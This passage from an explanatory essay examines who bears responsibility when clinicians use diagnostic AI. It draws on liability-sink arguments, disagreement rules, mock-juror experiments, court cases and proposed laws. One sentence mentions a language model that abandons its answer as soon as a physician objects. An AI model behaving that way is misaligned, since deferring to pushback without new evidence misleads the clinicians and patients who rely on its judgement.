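A defender of the argument could reply that the physician can ignore the system and make an unaided diagnosis. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, point out that this solves the problem only when the system agrees with the physician. If it disagrees, the physician again has to choose between their own diagnosis and the system's.

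Giving clinicians the last word can also make the diagnosis worse. A 2026 article in *JAMA*, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argues that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians with AI at the cognitive parts of medicine. According to Medical Economics, it cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a human improved results when humans were the better performers, but worsened them when the AI was. The article appears on the website of Khosla Ventures, which invests in AI companies and so has an interest in the article's conclusion. Still, the melanoma study fits the pattern, since clinicians with advice were less accurate than the system alone. If a hospital knows that its clinicians' overrides do more harm than good but still requires them to decide every case, it shares responsibility for the resulting errors.

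The third premise is too strong, because a careful check can fail. A more reasonable premise is that people who can check advice are responsible for how carefully they check it. But then the clinician is at fault only for a careless check, and the developer and the hospital are responsible for their checks too. A developer can test a system on thousands of patients, and a hospital can compare the system's output with later diagnoses. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* describes clinicians' errors as idiosyncratic and a system's errors as systematic, affecting whole groups of patients wherever the same model is used. A clinician who sees three patients from such a group in a year is unlikely to notice the pattern.

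### Blame without control

Lawton and colleagues compare clinicians to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine. A clinician who works with AI may become a "liability sink", absorbing blame for advice from a system that other people designed, bought and installed. They give the example of software that recommends insulin for diabetes. The clinician may not know that it is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds, and may also start to doubt a sound judgement of their own because the software disagrees. (Lawton's declaration of interests describes him as "a potential liability sink".)

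They see a similar problem in cars. In many Tesla crashes, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful. In countries such as the UK, the driver would probably still be liable. The comparison is imperfect because a clinician usually has more than a second, but in both cases someone has formal control without the time or information to use it.

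Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that organisations expect physicians to use AI to reduce errors and also to know when to override it. They described this burden as "immense, almost superhuman" (quoted in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, 2025). They want healthcare organisations to take on more of this work by giving physicians checklists for evaluating advice, tracking how patients fare, and reporting back on where the AI helps and where it doesn't. They also recommend practice on simulated patients.

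Other physicians worry more about clinicians giving up responsibility. Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that accountability will remain the clinician's role even if AI takes over more of diagnosis. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) explains their reasoning. They say that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that guidelines often don't fit that patient. Departing from the technically correct answer can therefore be good medicine, in their view, but someone has to take responsibility for it. They also think a clinician who is accountable for the outcome weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

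These positions are more compatible than they look. Parsons and Rodman say that ownership of a decision is real only if the clinician "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A clinician with 52 seconds for an alert can hardly reason about it. Lawton and colleagues would let clinicians keep the final decision. They suggest software could predict the result of each treatment instead of recommending one, so that clinician and patient decide together. Clinicians should then be more comfortable accepting liability, because they would understand the decision and have real control over it.

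Parsons and Rodman give a good reason for a clinician to explain each decision to the patient, but that doesn't put the clinician at fault whenever a decision turns out badly. Their point about having something to lose also applies to companies. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that software companies that can't be held liable for errors have little incentive to make their systems better than profitability requires. Professional regulators can remove a bad clinician, but the paper finds no comparable mechanism for these companies. It also argues that liability matters to clinicians even though their employers usually pay, because a lawsuit can still harm them professionally and personally.

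Too much blame may also lead clinicians to use AI badly. Tinglong Dai, who studies business analytics, modeled how physicians decide whether to consult AI when they fear a lawsuit. Johns Hopkins Medicine reports that the model predicts physicians will overuse AI when they expect it to agree with them and use it less when they are unsure, because they might then have to defend a decision to ignore its advice. This is a prediction based on incentives, not an observation of physicians at work, but if it is right, fear of blame would steer them away from the advice most likely to correct a mistake.

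### What disagreement obliges a clinician to do

*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses an argument from a 2020 paper by Grote and Berens, who imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify the same lesion differently, each with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't easily judge how much weight to give the algorithm's answer without knowing how it reached that answer. But Grote and Berens think that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice", because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts.

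Pozzi and colleagues object that people often exaggerate the accuracy of medical AI, and that clinicians have information that the system lacks, such as how ill the patient looks. The first objection is weaker than it used to be, at least for common illnesses in written cases. The second still matters, but it justifies an override only if the clinician has relevant information of this kind in the case at hand.

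Kempt and Nagel (2021) argue in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* that a physician can't settle a disagreement with an AI system the way two physicians can. Two physicians can exchange reasons, and the one in charge can then justify the final diagnosis. An AI system doesn't give reasons that the physician could challenge. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague who gives a conflicting opinion and dies before explaining it. They don't think the physician should simply adopt that colleague's diagnosis, even if the colleague had an excellent record.

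They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement". If the system contradicts the physician's first diagnosis, the physician must get a second opinion from another physician. If the system agrees, no further step is needed. They allow an exception where no doctor is available, because getting some care matters more in that case than assigning responsibility carefully.

The rule only works if the physician makes a diagnosis first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that physicians might consult the system first and then fit their own diagnosis to its answer. They suggest software that responds only after the physician has made a diagnosis, as well as an appeal to professional ethics. Language models have changed the problem since 2021 because a physician can now ask for reasons and argue with the model, but a model that changes its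 answer as soon as the physician objects is a poor substitute for a colleague.

A rule that requires another physician's opinion only when the physician and the system disagree does nothing about errors they share. Jongsma and Sand (2022) argue in *Agree to disagree* that agreement needs a justification as much as disagreement does. The physician and the system can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and the physician cannot tell whether they have if the system is opaque. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreement requires another physician's opinion, agreement does too. AI would then make diagnosis slower, which they consider a reason to reject the rule altogether.

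The melanoma study gives some idea of what each policy would cost:

| | Decisions to review | Wrong first diagnoses among them | Reviews per wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and system disagree | 505 | 359 | 1.4 |
| Clinician and system agree | 1,003 | 150 | 6.7 |

Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, another doctor would review a third of the decisions and see 71% of the clinicians' mistakes. Reviewing the agreements too would expose the remaining 29%, but finding each of those mistakes would take nearly five times as many reviews. Jongsma and Sand are right that agreement can be wrong, but that doesn't mean agreements deserve as much effort as disagreements. A hospital could review most disagreements and only those agreements where a mistake would be especially dangerous.

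A second opinion can also take too long. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small pulmonary embolism and a history of bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient without drugs. Finding another physician might delay urgent treatment, and that physician might suggest a third option. Pozzi and colleagues think the physician could instead treat the disagreement as a reason to reconsider, and perhaps choose a short course of blood thinners. They conclude that no standard protocol can handle every disagreement. That seems right, but a clinician still needs a way to tell when overriding the system is reasonable.

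### A test for a reasonable override

Before overriding a system, a clinician can do more to find out whether it is right, such as looking at the scan again, ordering a test or calling a colleague. This is worth doing when

chance that the system is right × harm avoided if it is > cost of looking further

The cost includes any harm to the patient from the test or the delay. The chance is what a competent clinician would have estimated at the time, which may be quite different from what someone would estimate after learning the answer.

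In the invented screening programme described earlier, 2.5% of the women whom only the system had flagged had cancer. Suppose that finding a cancer now instead of later saves 100 days of healthy life on average. Suppose also that recalling a woman for more tests costs her the equivalent of 5 days, because of the worry, the travel and the occasional needless biopsy. The expected benefit of recalling her is

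2.5% × 100 days = 2.5 days

This is less than 5 days, so a flag alone doesn't justify a recall. But a second look at the marked spot takes the reader perhaps two minutes, and it can show which women are more likely to have cancer. Suppose the reader looks again at 1,000 of these flags, 25 of which are cancers, with the following results:

| After the second look | Women | With cancer | Expected benefit of a recall | Reasonable decision |
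|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot looks suspicious | 200 | 20 (10%) | 10 days | recall |
| Spot looks harmless | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 0.6 days | override the flag |

The reader wrongly overrides the system for five women with cancer, but none of those decisions is careless. A reader who dismissed all 1,000 flags without looking would be careless every time, even though 975 of the dismissals would be correct.

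The second look is worth the time even after counting its side effects. It finds 20 cancers, which saves 2,000 days, and leads to 200 recalls, which lose 1,000 days. The net gain is 1,000 days, or one day for each two-minute look. However, the programme produces 489 of these flags for every 10,000 women, so the second looks would take about 16 hours. If the hospital doesn't provide those hours, the reader may be unable to do what the test requires.

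The same rule applies when the system agrees with the clinician, except that the first term becomes the chance that both are wrong. That chance is usually smaller than the chance of being wrong when they disagree, but a large enough harm can still justify another diagnostic test. The rule also helps identify when a second opinion isn't worth waiting for. In the embolism case, delay adds to the harm of checking further, and if treatment can't wait, the physician should choose whichever option has the lower expected harm.

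The test is imperfect because clinicians rarely know the chance that a system is right about a particular patient, and patients differ in how much they mind a needless biopsy. It is still useful for judging fault because it focuses on what the clinician could have known and done. If the hospital or developer had the relevant figures and didn't share them, the clinician can hardly be at fault for not using them.

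### Fault in each kind of error

The clinician, the developer and the hospital can each contribute to any of the four kinds of wrong diagnosis. The table gives examples of how each might be at fault.

| Error | Clinician | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | skips a test that was still needed | conceals a group of patients for whom the system often fails | shows the advice first, then treats agreement as an independent check |
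| Mistaken acceptance | drops a well-supported diagnosis without an easy check | displays a weak guess as a confident answer | leaves too little time for checking |
| Mistaken override | dismisses a serious warning unread | displays alerts unreliably or where clinicians won't see them | sets the threshold so low that nearly every alert is false |
| Unprompted change to a wrong answer | changes a diagnosis without any new reason | supplies an explanation based on a feature that isn't there | keeps such explanations on screen after clinicians report them |

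Shared errors can look blameless because the clinician had support for the diagnosis. In the earlier example, a physician cancelled a scan for an embolism because a language model agreed that the patient had strained a muscle. That might have been reasonable if the model had judged the case independently, but if the physician had typed "probably muscle strain" into the question, the model's agreement was almost no evidence for the diagnosis. Whether the physician was at fault then depends partly on whether anyone had explained this problem. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research and quality, warns that clinicians may examine an AI output less thoroughly when it confirms what they already suspect, so a hospital that introduces such a model has good reason to train people in how to question it.

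Whether a clinician is at fault for accepting wrong advice depends mainly on whether they could have checked it. A radiologist who abandons a correct reading without looking at the spot the software marked has skipped an easy check. A physician who accepts a score that nobody could verify in time may have done nothing wrong. If a hospital introduces AI and then leaves radiologists too little time per scan to check its answers, the hospital may be more at fault than the radiologist.

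A developer may be at fault if it knew, or should have discovered, that its system's mistakes were concentrated in some group and didn't warn anyone. The mistakes alone don't show fault, since every diagnostic test is sometimes wrong. Nor does the fact that the developer of the fracture software described earlier hadn't trained it specifically on children with brittle bones. But if a developer knew of a gap like that and sold the software to a specialist clinic without mentioning it, the clinic's radiologists would have a strong complaint.

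When a clinician wrongly overrides an alert, the hospital's choice of threshold can matter as much as the clinician's decision. A hospital may have good reason to set a low threshold and accept many false alarms when the disease is deadly and the check is quick. That choice is harder to defend if the hospital knows that clinicians have stopped reading the alerts. A clinician who ignores a warning about a dangerous illness may be at fault even if most earlier warnings were false.

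One party's fault doesn't reduce another's. A developer who hides a weakness is just as much at fault when a radiologist is also careless. Sometimes the physician, developer and healthcare organisation have all done their jobs properly. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association assigns separate responsibilities to each of the three, and argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much is outside their control. The argument is sound, although we would expect the association to favour this view because it represents physicians.

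### Judging with hindsight

People who judge a decision usually know how it turned out, and this can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result depended on luck.

In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where a patient had been harmed. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other, and each reviewer saw only one. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed the harm from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points when they changed it from permanent to temporary. The severity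 of the harm therefore influenced how reviewers judged the same care.

The same bias can affect an investigation of an override. An investigator who knows that a woman had cancer may find it hard to believe that anyone dismissed the marked spot on her mammogram. But the reader saw it among hundreds of similar marks, nearly all of them harmless. The system's flag strengthens the bias, because it looks like a clear warning once the investigator knows that it was right.

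Hospitals can reduce this bias by asking reviewers to judge the decision using only what the clinician could see at the time, before telling them the outcome. They can also mix in cases that ended well, so that a reviewer can't assume that something went wrong. Reviewing those cases would help hospitals catch careless decisions too. If the hospital in the screening example investigated only missed cancers, it would question the careful reader about five reasonable decisions and never examine the 975 flags that the careless reader dismissed correctly but without looking.

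## How courts and jurors assign liability

Suppose a patient arrives at a hospital with signs of a stroke. The emergency physician wants to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots. The drug would be dangerous if the patient's brain were bleeding, so she orders a CT scan first. The radiologist reports no bleeding, but there is a bleed. The drug makes it worse, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage.

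To win a negligence case against the radiologist in an American court, the patient has to prove four things, each more likely than not:

1. The radiologist owed him a duty of care. This is rarely in dispute.
2. The radiologist breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, which is roughly the care that a competent physician in the same specialty would give with the resources available.
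3. The breach caused the injury. This requires a counterfactual test like the one described earlier, but applied to the radiologist's carelessness instead of the software's advice.
4. The patient suffered an injury.

A radiologist is liable only if their carelessness hurt the patient. Someone who reads a scan carelessly but spots a bleed by luck therefore isn't liable. Even if the patient was badly hurt, neither is a careful radiologist who missed a bleed that most colleagues would also have missed.

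### The standard of care and the system's advice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies these rules to a physician who receives advice from AI. Its example is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI system to recommend her chemotherapy dose. The system can recommend the standard dose or a non-standard one, the recommendation can be right or wrong for her, and the physician can follow or reject it. This gives eight possibilities, assuming that one of the two doses would help her and the other would injure her.

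| Dose the AI recommends | AI's advice | Physician | Dose given | Patient | Physician probably liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | right | follows | standard | recovers | no |
| Standard | right | rejects | non-standard | injured | **yes** |
| Standard | wrong | follows | standard | injured | no |
| Standard | wrong | rejects | non-standard | recovers | no |
| Non-standard | right | follows | non-standard | recovers | no |
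| Non-standard | right | rejects | standard | injured | no |
| Non-standard | wrong | follows | non-standard | injured | **yes** |
| Non-standard | wrong | rejects | standard | recovers | no |

The patient is injured in four of the eight cases. The physician is probably liable in the two where the patient received the non-standard dose, and probably not liable in the two where the patient received the standard dose. In each pair, the AI was right in one case and wrong in the other, so liability depends on whether the treatment was standard, not on whether the AI was right.

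This gives physicians a reason to follow AI only when it recommends what they would have done anyway. The three law professors worried that patients could then lose the benefit of a system that outperforms physicians, MedTech Dive reported.

Liability would change if following AI became part of the standard of care. A physician who gave a non-standard dose on the AI's wrong advice could then cite that advice as a defense. Eventually, a physician who rejected correct advice and gave the standard dose might be liable. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expect the first change well before the second because this area of law is conservative. American courts typically protect physicians who follow the practice of a "respectable minority" of their profession, even if that practice is outdated.

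Approval by regulators and guidelines from medical societies could speed up both changes. But courts would mainly consider what competent physicians do, as expert witnesses describe it. AI might therefore become part of the standard of care for reading brain scans years before it does for choosing drugs.

The grid fits treatments better than diagnoses. An oncologist can defend a dose as the standard one, but a radiologist who missed a bleed can't defend "no bleeding" as the standard answer. A court would ask whether a competent colleague would also have missed it and, if software had flagged the scan, how that colleague would have responded. The grid also omits the physician's first opinion, so it can't distinguish a physician who switched to the software's wrong answer from one who had already made the same error.

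### What courts have decided so far

Courts had said very little about these questions by late 2026. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) still describes a shortage of real negligence cases involving medical AI. One reason is that most malpractice claims settle out of court and out of the public record, and the rest can take years (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*). The grid is therefore still mostly a prediction from general principles.

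*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death suit that reached the Alabama Supreme Court and involved a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. The agreement relied on the argument that whoever has the final say is responsible. This protected the developer, but it doesn't help a doctor decide when to doubt the tool.

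Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. He was describing AI in general. The Alabama case shows that medical software may be different, because a clinician usually makes the final decision.

### How mock jurors judge a missed bleed

With so few verdicts to study, researchers ask members of the public to judge invented cases. Michael Bernstein, who also led the chest X-ray experiment with planted AI labels, and his colleagues used the case of the stroke patient in a study published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. One group of 652 people judged the radiologist who missed the brain bleed, and another group of 682 judged a radiologist who missed a lung cancer. Each person read one of five versions of the case and decided whether the radiologist had met the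 duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
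| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, a correct flag from the AI clearly hurt the radiologist. The share of jurors who sided with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. When the AI missed the bleed, the share was about 6 points lower than with no AI, which could easily be chance. Each version had only about 130 jurors, so a real benefit to the radiologist of about ten points could have gone undetected.

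Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong helped the radiologist in both cases, though much less in the lung cancer case. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect". A juror who believes that will see no excuse for rejecting the AI's flag. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the study didn't ask jurors how accurate they thought the AI was.

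The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working also mattered. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes an experiment in which 282 people read about the brain bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the flag, and found no bleeding either time. 74.7% of jurors (106 of 142) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) when the radiologist read it twice. *Nature Health* published the study in March 2026.

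The jurors may have been rewarding the extra effort, but a stricter juror could have blamed the radiologist for missing the bleed twice. In the double reading, the radiologist looked at the scan more often than in the single reading and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The experiment can't show which difference mattered to the jurors. If it was the independent opinion, a hospital could protect its radiologists by having them record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. That record would also help investigators work out whether the AI's advice caused an error.

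The experiment also does not show that double reading would help when the AI misses the bleed too, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes.

### Following and rejecting advice about treatment

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had American adults each read one of four versions of a chemotherapy case. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

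Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment a few years later in the United States and extended it to Germany. Because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, they surveyed German physicians as well as members of the public. The table gives the average ratings. A higher rating means respondents judged the decision more reasonable, which implies a lower risk of liability.

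| AI's recommendation and physician's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

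These ratings don't match the prediction by Price and colleagues that a physician who rejects a non-standard recommendation and gives the standard dose should be safe from liability. The 2020 participants rated that decision less reasonable than giving five times the standard dose on the AI's advice. In the later samples the difference wasn't statistically significant, so rejecting the unusual advice didn't clearly protect the physician there either.

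Tobia and colleagues point out that in the two versions participants rated most reasonable, the physician accepted the AI's advice and the patient was harmed, so the advice was wrong. In the other two, the physician rejected correct advice. This resembles the brain-bleed result, in which a mistaken override also looked worse than making the same error as the AI.

The size of the effect is less stable than its direction. Rejecting a standard recommendation lowered the American rating by 1.90 points in 2020 but by only 0.71 in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues reasonably call their result a replication, since the pattern was similar, but a physician or insurer who relied on the 2020 figure would probably have overestimated the risk. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the two studies may have sampled different kinds of people.

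The German physicians were more lenient than either public group, and they rated accepting non-standard advice as highly as accepting standard advice. But they worked at academic hospitals, and most weren't the experienced expert witnesses a German court would appoint.

### Older experiments with simpler aids

Researchers studied these questions long before the current systems existed. In Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), *Physician evaluation following medical errors*, 166 medical students and 154 other undergraduates read about a doctor whose patient had a bad outcome. The doctor had agreed with a computerised aid, followed it against his own opinion, defied it, or used no aid. These cases correspond roughly to a shared error, a mistaken acceptance, a mistaken override and an unaided error. This is the only experiment here that separates shared errors from mistaken acceptances.

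Participants found the doctor less at fault if he had agreed with the aid or followed it. If he had defied it, they found him about as much at fault as if he had used none. Bernstein's jurors did not clearly blame the radiologist less for agreeing with the AI, but they did blame the radiologist more for contradicting it. In both experiments, people judged a doctor more harshly for defying the software than for making the same mistake as the software. The results differ on whether a doctor who plans to use his own judgement would be blamed less if he didn't use the software at all.

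Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008), in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*, used a more realistic method. They mailed American adults eligible for jury service a DVD of a staged malpractice trial, in which a physician had decided, with or without a scoring aid, whether to operate for suspected appendicitis. Jurors were more likely to side with a physician who had operated when there were many symptoms or held off when there were few. Using the aid did not affect the verdict, but among jurors who found against the physician, those whose physician had defied the aid wanted a harsher punishment.

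A conference abstract from two years earlier, *Does Decision Aid Use Influence Malpractice Verdicts?*, reports that 249 of 655 jurors found against the physician, and that jurors were more likely to do so when he had ignored an aid that pointed to appendicitis. The published paper's summary doesn't repeat the second result, which is therefore weak evidence that ignoring an aid affects the verdict itself.

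### Is a mistaken override worse than a shared error?

There is a good argument that a radiologist who misses a bleed should be more liable if the software flagged it than if the software missed it too. A flag warns the radiologist while the patient can still be helped, and looking again usually takes little time. A radiologist who ignores the flag has therefore passed up an easy chance to prevent the injury, a chance the radiologist would not have had if the software had also missed the bleed.

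The software's result is also evidence about how hard the bleed was to see. Suppose radiologists miss 200 bleeds, of which 100 are plain enough that a competent colleague would have seen them and 100 are subtle. The software flags 95 of the plain ones and 50 of the subtle ones.

| Software's result | Plain bleeds | Subtle bleeds | Share that were plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 50 | 66% |
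| Missed | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| All missed bleeds | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Before hearing about the software, a juror should consider the bleed equally likely to have been plain or subtle. The juror should then raise the chance that it was plain from 50% to 66% if the software flagged it, or lower that chance to 9% if the software missed it. Here, a miss should help the radiologist's defense far more than a flag should hurt it. The same holds for any software that catches most of the bleeds radiologists miss, because its misses are rarer than its flags and so more informative.

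Bernstein's jurors did the reverse, responding more to the AI's flag (almost 17 points) than to its miss (only about 6). Once they knew that only 1% of the AI's "normal" results were wrong, the share who sided with the patient fell to 34%, which is closer to what the example recommends. Jurors who didn't know the rate probably gave the radiologist too little credit for a miss that the AI shared. Some extra penalty is still defensible when the AI flagged the bleed, because the flag gave the radiologist a reason to look again and also showed that the bleed was detectable.

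The opposing argument is that fault should depend on how carefully the radiologist worked, which can't be judged from the software's answer. A radiologist who glances at a scan because the software called it normal has been less careful than one who studies a spot the software flagged and decides it is normal. If both miss a bleed, jurors who hold only the second liable are punishing the more careful of the two. Jurors in the second case also know that the flag was right, which makes them prone to the hindsight bias described earlier.

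A correct flag is relevant to fault, but overriding it doesn't by itself establish fault. Jurors also need to know what the radiologist did after seeing the flag and how often such flags are right. A high rate of false flags isn't always an excuse. Jurors who heard that half of the software's flags were correct became more lenient, presumably because they had imagined something close to 100%. But at that rate a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which by the test for a reasonable override should worry a radiologist a great deal and is a strong reason to look very carefully before anyone gives t-PA.

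### From mock trials to real ones

A vignette is much simpler than a trial. Participants in the online studies read a short account and answered without hearing opposing experts or discussing the case with other jurors. At trial, an expert for the radiologist might explain why the bleed was hard to see, and the patient's expert might show the jury the exact spot the software had marked. These percentages don't reflect the effect of such testimony. Many participants also read carelessly. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who completed their study for failing comprehension checks, although including them didn't change the main result.

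The vignettes also start with an injured patient, so their results estimate the chance that a physician is held liable once harm has occurred. A physician deciding whether to follow advice also has to consider the chance of harm. If the advice is probably wrong, following it could increase the total risk of a lawsuit, even if jurors are more lenient toward physicians who follow advice.

Experiments like these are therefore better at comparing versions of a case than at predicting verdicts. They do not show that a radiologist who ignores a correct flag has a 73% chance of losing in court. The comparisons can still matter for cases that settle before reaching a jury, because lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind.

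The way jurors assign liability may also affect what radiologists do. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". When they go along with the AI for this reason, the patient has to go through follow-up tests, and everyone pays for them. Doctors call this defensive medicine, meaning care that protects the clinician from a lawsuit more than it helps the patient.

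In the invented screening programme described earlier, a reader who recalled every woman flagged only by the software would never have to defend a dismissed flag, but nearly all of those recalls would be needless. The healthy women could hardly sue over a recall that found nothing, so the reader faces almost no legal risk from a needless recall but considerable risk from a wrong dismissal. None of the mock-juror studies measured whether clinicians order more tests for this reason, so the size of the effect is unknown.

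### Hospitals

A patient can also sue the hospital. American hospitals are generally liable for the negligence of their employees. These often include nurses but not physicians, many of whom are independent contractors. A hospital may still be liable for a contractor's negligence if it presented the physician as its own and the patient relied on that. In either case, the patient first has to show that somebody was negligent in using the AI.

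The hospital can also be negligent in its own right. It must check physicians' competence before they start practising there and periodically afterwards, and a court might extend this duty to the software the hospital buys. In the closest precedent, *Parker v St Vincent Hospital*, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold a hospital strictly liable for a defective jaw implant that the treating physician had chosen, but left open whether the hospital should have investigated the implant's safety. The judges wondered whether such a duty would merely make hospitals repeat the FDA's work with far less data.

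That objection is weaker for diagnostic software. A hospital can't learn much about an implant from a few dozen patients, but it can find out fairly quickly how many of its software's flags are false and whether its clinicians still read them, which is information the FDA doesn't have.

### Developers

A patient who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer was careless. Product liability favours patients more, because the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took every possible care. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. If a developer trained a model mainly on white patients and didn't warn that it might be unreliable for others, a Black patient harmed by the model could argue that both the design and the warnings were defective.

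American courts have mostly been reluctant to apply product liability rules to healthcare software. They have tended to treat it as a service, on the grounds that it only makes recommendations and the physician decides. That reasoning gets weaker as software gets harder for physicians to check.

FDA review gives most developers little protection from lawsuits. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest review, premarket approval, blocks state-law claims that a device was unsafe. But almost all AI devices reach the market through a different review, in which the developer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), the court had allowed claims against a device cleared this way, because that review focuses on equivalence, not safety.

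Federal law exempts some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and therefore from FDA device review. To qualify, the software must meet several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images can't qualify. The FDA's guidance on decision support explains how the agency applies these conditions.

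The condition about independent review also affects who is likely to be blamed. A developer that meets it can say that the clinician was able to check the advice, which is the second premise of the argument from the last word. But a clinician may be able to read the software's reasons without being able to tell whether they are good, and in several of the experiments described earlier, explanations did little to stop clinicians from following wrong advice. A court that assumes the clinician could check the advice because the developer met the condition could hold the clinician responsible for not making a check that was impossible in practice.

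The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is better for patients. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The patient still has to show that the software was defective, and a wrong diagnosis alone doesn't prove that. But a court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The developer also owes the patient the same amount even if someone else, such as a clinician, contributed to the harm. A defence like the one that succeeded in Alabama should therefore be much harder to make in the EU.

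### Physicians ask for protection

In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for any resulting harmful errors.

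The AMA's best example is an AI system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to check the data behind it. It makes sense to shift liability to the people who control that data, because they can fix the problem and the physician can't.

Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how well the systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. Developers can already accept liability voluntarily. Digital Diagnostics, which makes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and assumes liability for injuries the system causes.

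A law like the one the AMA wants would have to define what it means to use a system "as intended". A physician who follows wrong advice from an approved system would presumably meet that definition. It is less clear whether a radiologist who studies a correct flag and rejects it would. A law that protected only the first physician would add to the pressure Baird describes, giving clinicians another reason to accept advice they believe is wrong.
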